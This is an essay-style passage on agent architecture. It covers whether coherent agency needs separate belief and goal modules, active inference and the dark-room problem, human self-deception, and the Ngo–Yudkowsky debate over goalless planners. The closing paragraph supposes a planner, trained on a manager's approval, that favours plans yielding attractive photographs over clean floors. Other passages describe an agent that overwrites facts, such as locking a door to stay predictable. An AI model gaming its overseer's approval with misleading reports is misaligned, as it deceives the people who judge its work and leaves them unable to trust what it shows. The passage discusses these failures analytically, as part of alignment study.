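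A policy without distinct modules can be coherent within the range of its training. If training has rewarded a cleaning robot for returning to stubborn stains, it will return to them, even without a module that represents the belief "still dirty" or the standard "should be clean". This is a counterexample to the claim that coherence requires distinct modules. A defender of that claim could answer that the separation has moved outside the agent, to the source of the reward, but this is different from claiming that the agent itself needs distinct modules. Distinct modules become more useful as goals and situations become more varied, because they let the agent apply old knowledge to a new purpose.

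### One quantity for perception and action

Active inference is a more ambitious challenge. It is a theory of the brain, also used to design artificial agents, in which perception and action reduce the same quantity, called free energy. If q is the agent's belief about the hidden state of the world and o is its observation,

free energy = (relative entropy of q from the correct belief given o) − ln p(o)

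Perception reduces the first term by moving q towards the correct belief. Action reduces the second by bringing about observations that have a high probability, p(o), under the agent's model. The agent's goals take the form of expectations rather than a separate reward function. For example, a cleaning robot expects to see clean floors and acts to make this come true.

An obvious objection is that such a robot will believe what it wants. Suppose its preference for clean floors is encoded as 9 to 1 odds that any floor is clean, and the camera evidence then favours dirt by 4 to 1. The combined odds are 9 to 4, so the robot is 69% sure that the floor is clean. Without the preference, it would have started from even odds and ended up 20% sure.

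*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) avoids this by using two models. A prediction model, combined with the available data, provides the agent's beliefs about what has already happened, and a preference model specifies what the agent would like to happen next. The robot then believes that the floor is probably dirty now, prefers it to be clean later, and starts cleaning. Levine's fix to control as inference similarly kept reward from affecting beliefs about the world. In this form, active inference is weak evidence against the need for separation, because it uses one formula for belief and desire but keeps their sources separate.

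A shared quantity can also hide the difference between learning a fact and changing it. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves that an agent can achieve perfect prediction either by identifying the relevant hidden facts or by overwriting them. The robot could reduce its errors by learning where people usually drop crumbs, or by locking the door so that nobody comes in. Overwriting is not always a fault, since cleaning a floor also replaces an uncertain state with a known one. But the robot can't determine from a measure of prediction alone which facts it should leave as they are.

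This leads to the dark-room problem. An agent whose only goal is to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because everything in it is predictable. The cleaning robot that parks in front of a blank wall does the same. Some learned world models fail in a similar way by giving every input nearly the same internal representation, which reduces their prediction error.

Defenders of active inference have several replies to the dark-room problem. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) adjusts a scaling parameter so that the agent chooses actions likely to improve its world model instead of actions with predictable results. In *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), both curiosity and preferences drive the agent, which in one simulation prefers to be near the centre of a maze. Curiosity gives such an agent a reason to leave the dark room, much as it kept the knowledge-seeking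 agent away from the delusion box. An agent can also expect to be somewhere light and well supplied, which makes the dark room surprising.

The last reply depends on where the expectations come from. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) acknowledges that a modeller must define the preferences or the agent must learn them. In its grid example, an agent with informative preferences could find its way by planning four steps ahead, while an agent that knew only the final goal was "blind" and had to plan all eight.

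Learned preferences create another difficulty. In *Active inference* (2019), agents learn what to prefer from their own observations, and an agent counts as successful if it learns and then maintains a consistent set of behaviours. Suppose the robot starts with one imaginary observation of a clean floor and one of a dirty floor, then sees 18 dirty floors in a row. Its learned preference for dirty floors is now 19/20, so it could consistently leave floors dirty and still count as successful.

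By that definition, the robot is succeeding. It meets the low bar for coherence but, as premise 4 predicts, it has no standard by which the dirty office could count as a failure. So active inference shows that an agent can use one objective for perception and action, but the versions that pursue a goal in the world still need preferences that experience doesn't simply overwrite.

### People who believe what they like

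Humans are the most familiar agents whose desires influence their beliefs. In the experiments on threat, fear made people worse at identifying what they saw, yet the same people hold jobs and raise children. An agent can therefore pursue goals coherently even if its desires have some influence on its beliefs.

One reply is that people's modules are fairly well separated where mistakes have serious consequences. On Byrnes's account, people deceive themselves mainly where mistakes do them little harm, so someone may judge sensibly whether to carry an umbrella but reason badly about politics. If so, coherence is a matter of degree, varies by subject, and weakens as desire gains more control over belief. This fits the examples, but nobody seems to have measured whether the people who deceive themselves most also pursue their goals least effectively.

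People can also tamper with their own standard of success to some extent. Nothing stops a solitaire player from moving a card illegally and claiming a win at any time. Most don't, because they know from experience that a win they can have whenever they like soon becomes worthless. The satisfaction depends on events the player doesn't control, and players who forget this tend to get bored.

The human case therefore shows that agency does not require strict separation between modules. It is compatible with the weaker condition that unfavorable information must eventually reach the agent's decision module.

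### Planning without wanting

Some researchers would take separation much further and put goals and capabilities in different systems. Human institutions already do this. A doctor treating a patient in a coma uses her own knowledge to plan for goals based on the patient's wishes, and a company's board makes plans for a legal entity that can't think.

Richard Ngo proposed an AI version in his dialogue with Yudkowsky, which Alexander's *Practically a Book Review* describes. Ngo imagined a planner that receives a description of a situation and a goal, and outputs a plan. It would treat the real world and the world of Harry Potter the same way, by finding a path from a starting point to an end. People would decide whether to carry out the plan. Such a system seems to be very capable without having any desire to use its abilities.

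Yudkowsky agreed that the proposal makes sense and that the planner might be somewhat less dangerous than an ordinary agent. But he doubted that training would reliably produce it, since a system trained on hypothetical problems would not necessarily care only about them. He also argued that the danger comes from the structure of planning, not from an inner property of wanting things. He said the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from being a dangerous agent, because someone could give it the real world as its hypothetical and connect its output to machines that carry out the plans.

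Alexander imagines a perfect text predictor. If asked to continue a story about what a malevolent superintelligence did in our present situation, it would have to work out exactly what such an agent would do. The predictor has no malevolent goal, but it contains an accurate model of an agent that has one, and someone could connect that model to an output.

Ngo suggested keeping only the broad outline of each plan, hoping to remove details that might harm the people who use it. He admitted that the helpful and harmful parts of a plan do not differ in kind and may not be separable, but he thought one could be much larger than the other. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a good part and a bad part and hoping to keep only the good part.

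If Ngo's planner is possible, a system can have nearly all the abilities of an agent without having a goal, so goals and capabilities are separable in principle. But separating them doesn't by itself protect the beliefs that success depends on. Suppose an office manager wants clean floors, a planning system writes instructions, and a robot carries them out. The manager learns about the floors from photographs that the robot sends. If the developers train the planner on the manager's approval, plans that produce attractive photographs will score as well as plans that produce clean floors, and they may be easier to find. They would no longer score as well if the manager walked through the office before approving the work.
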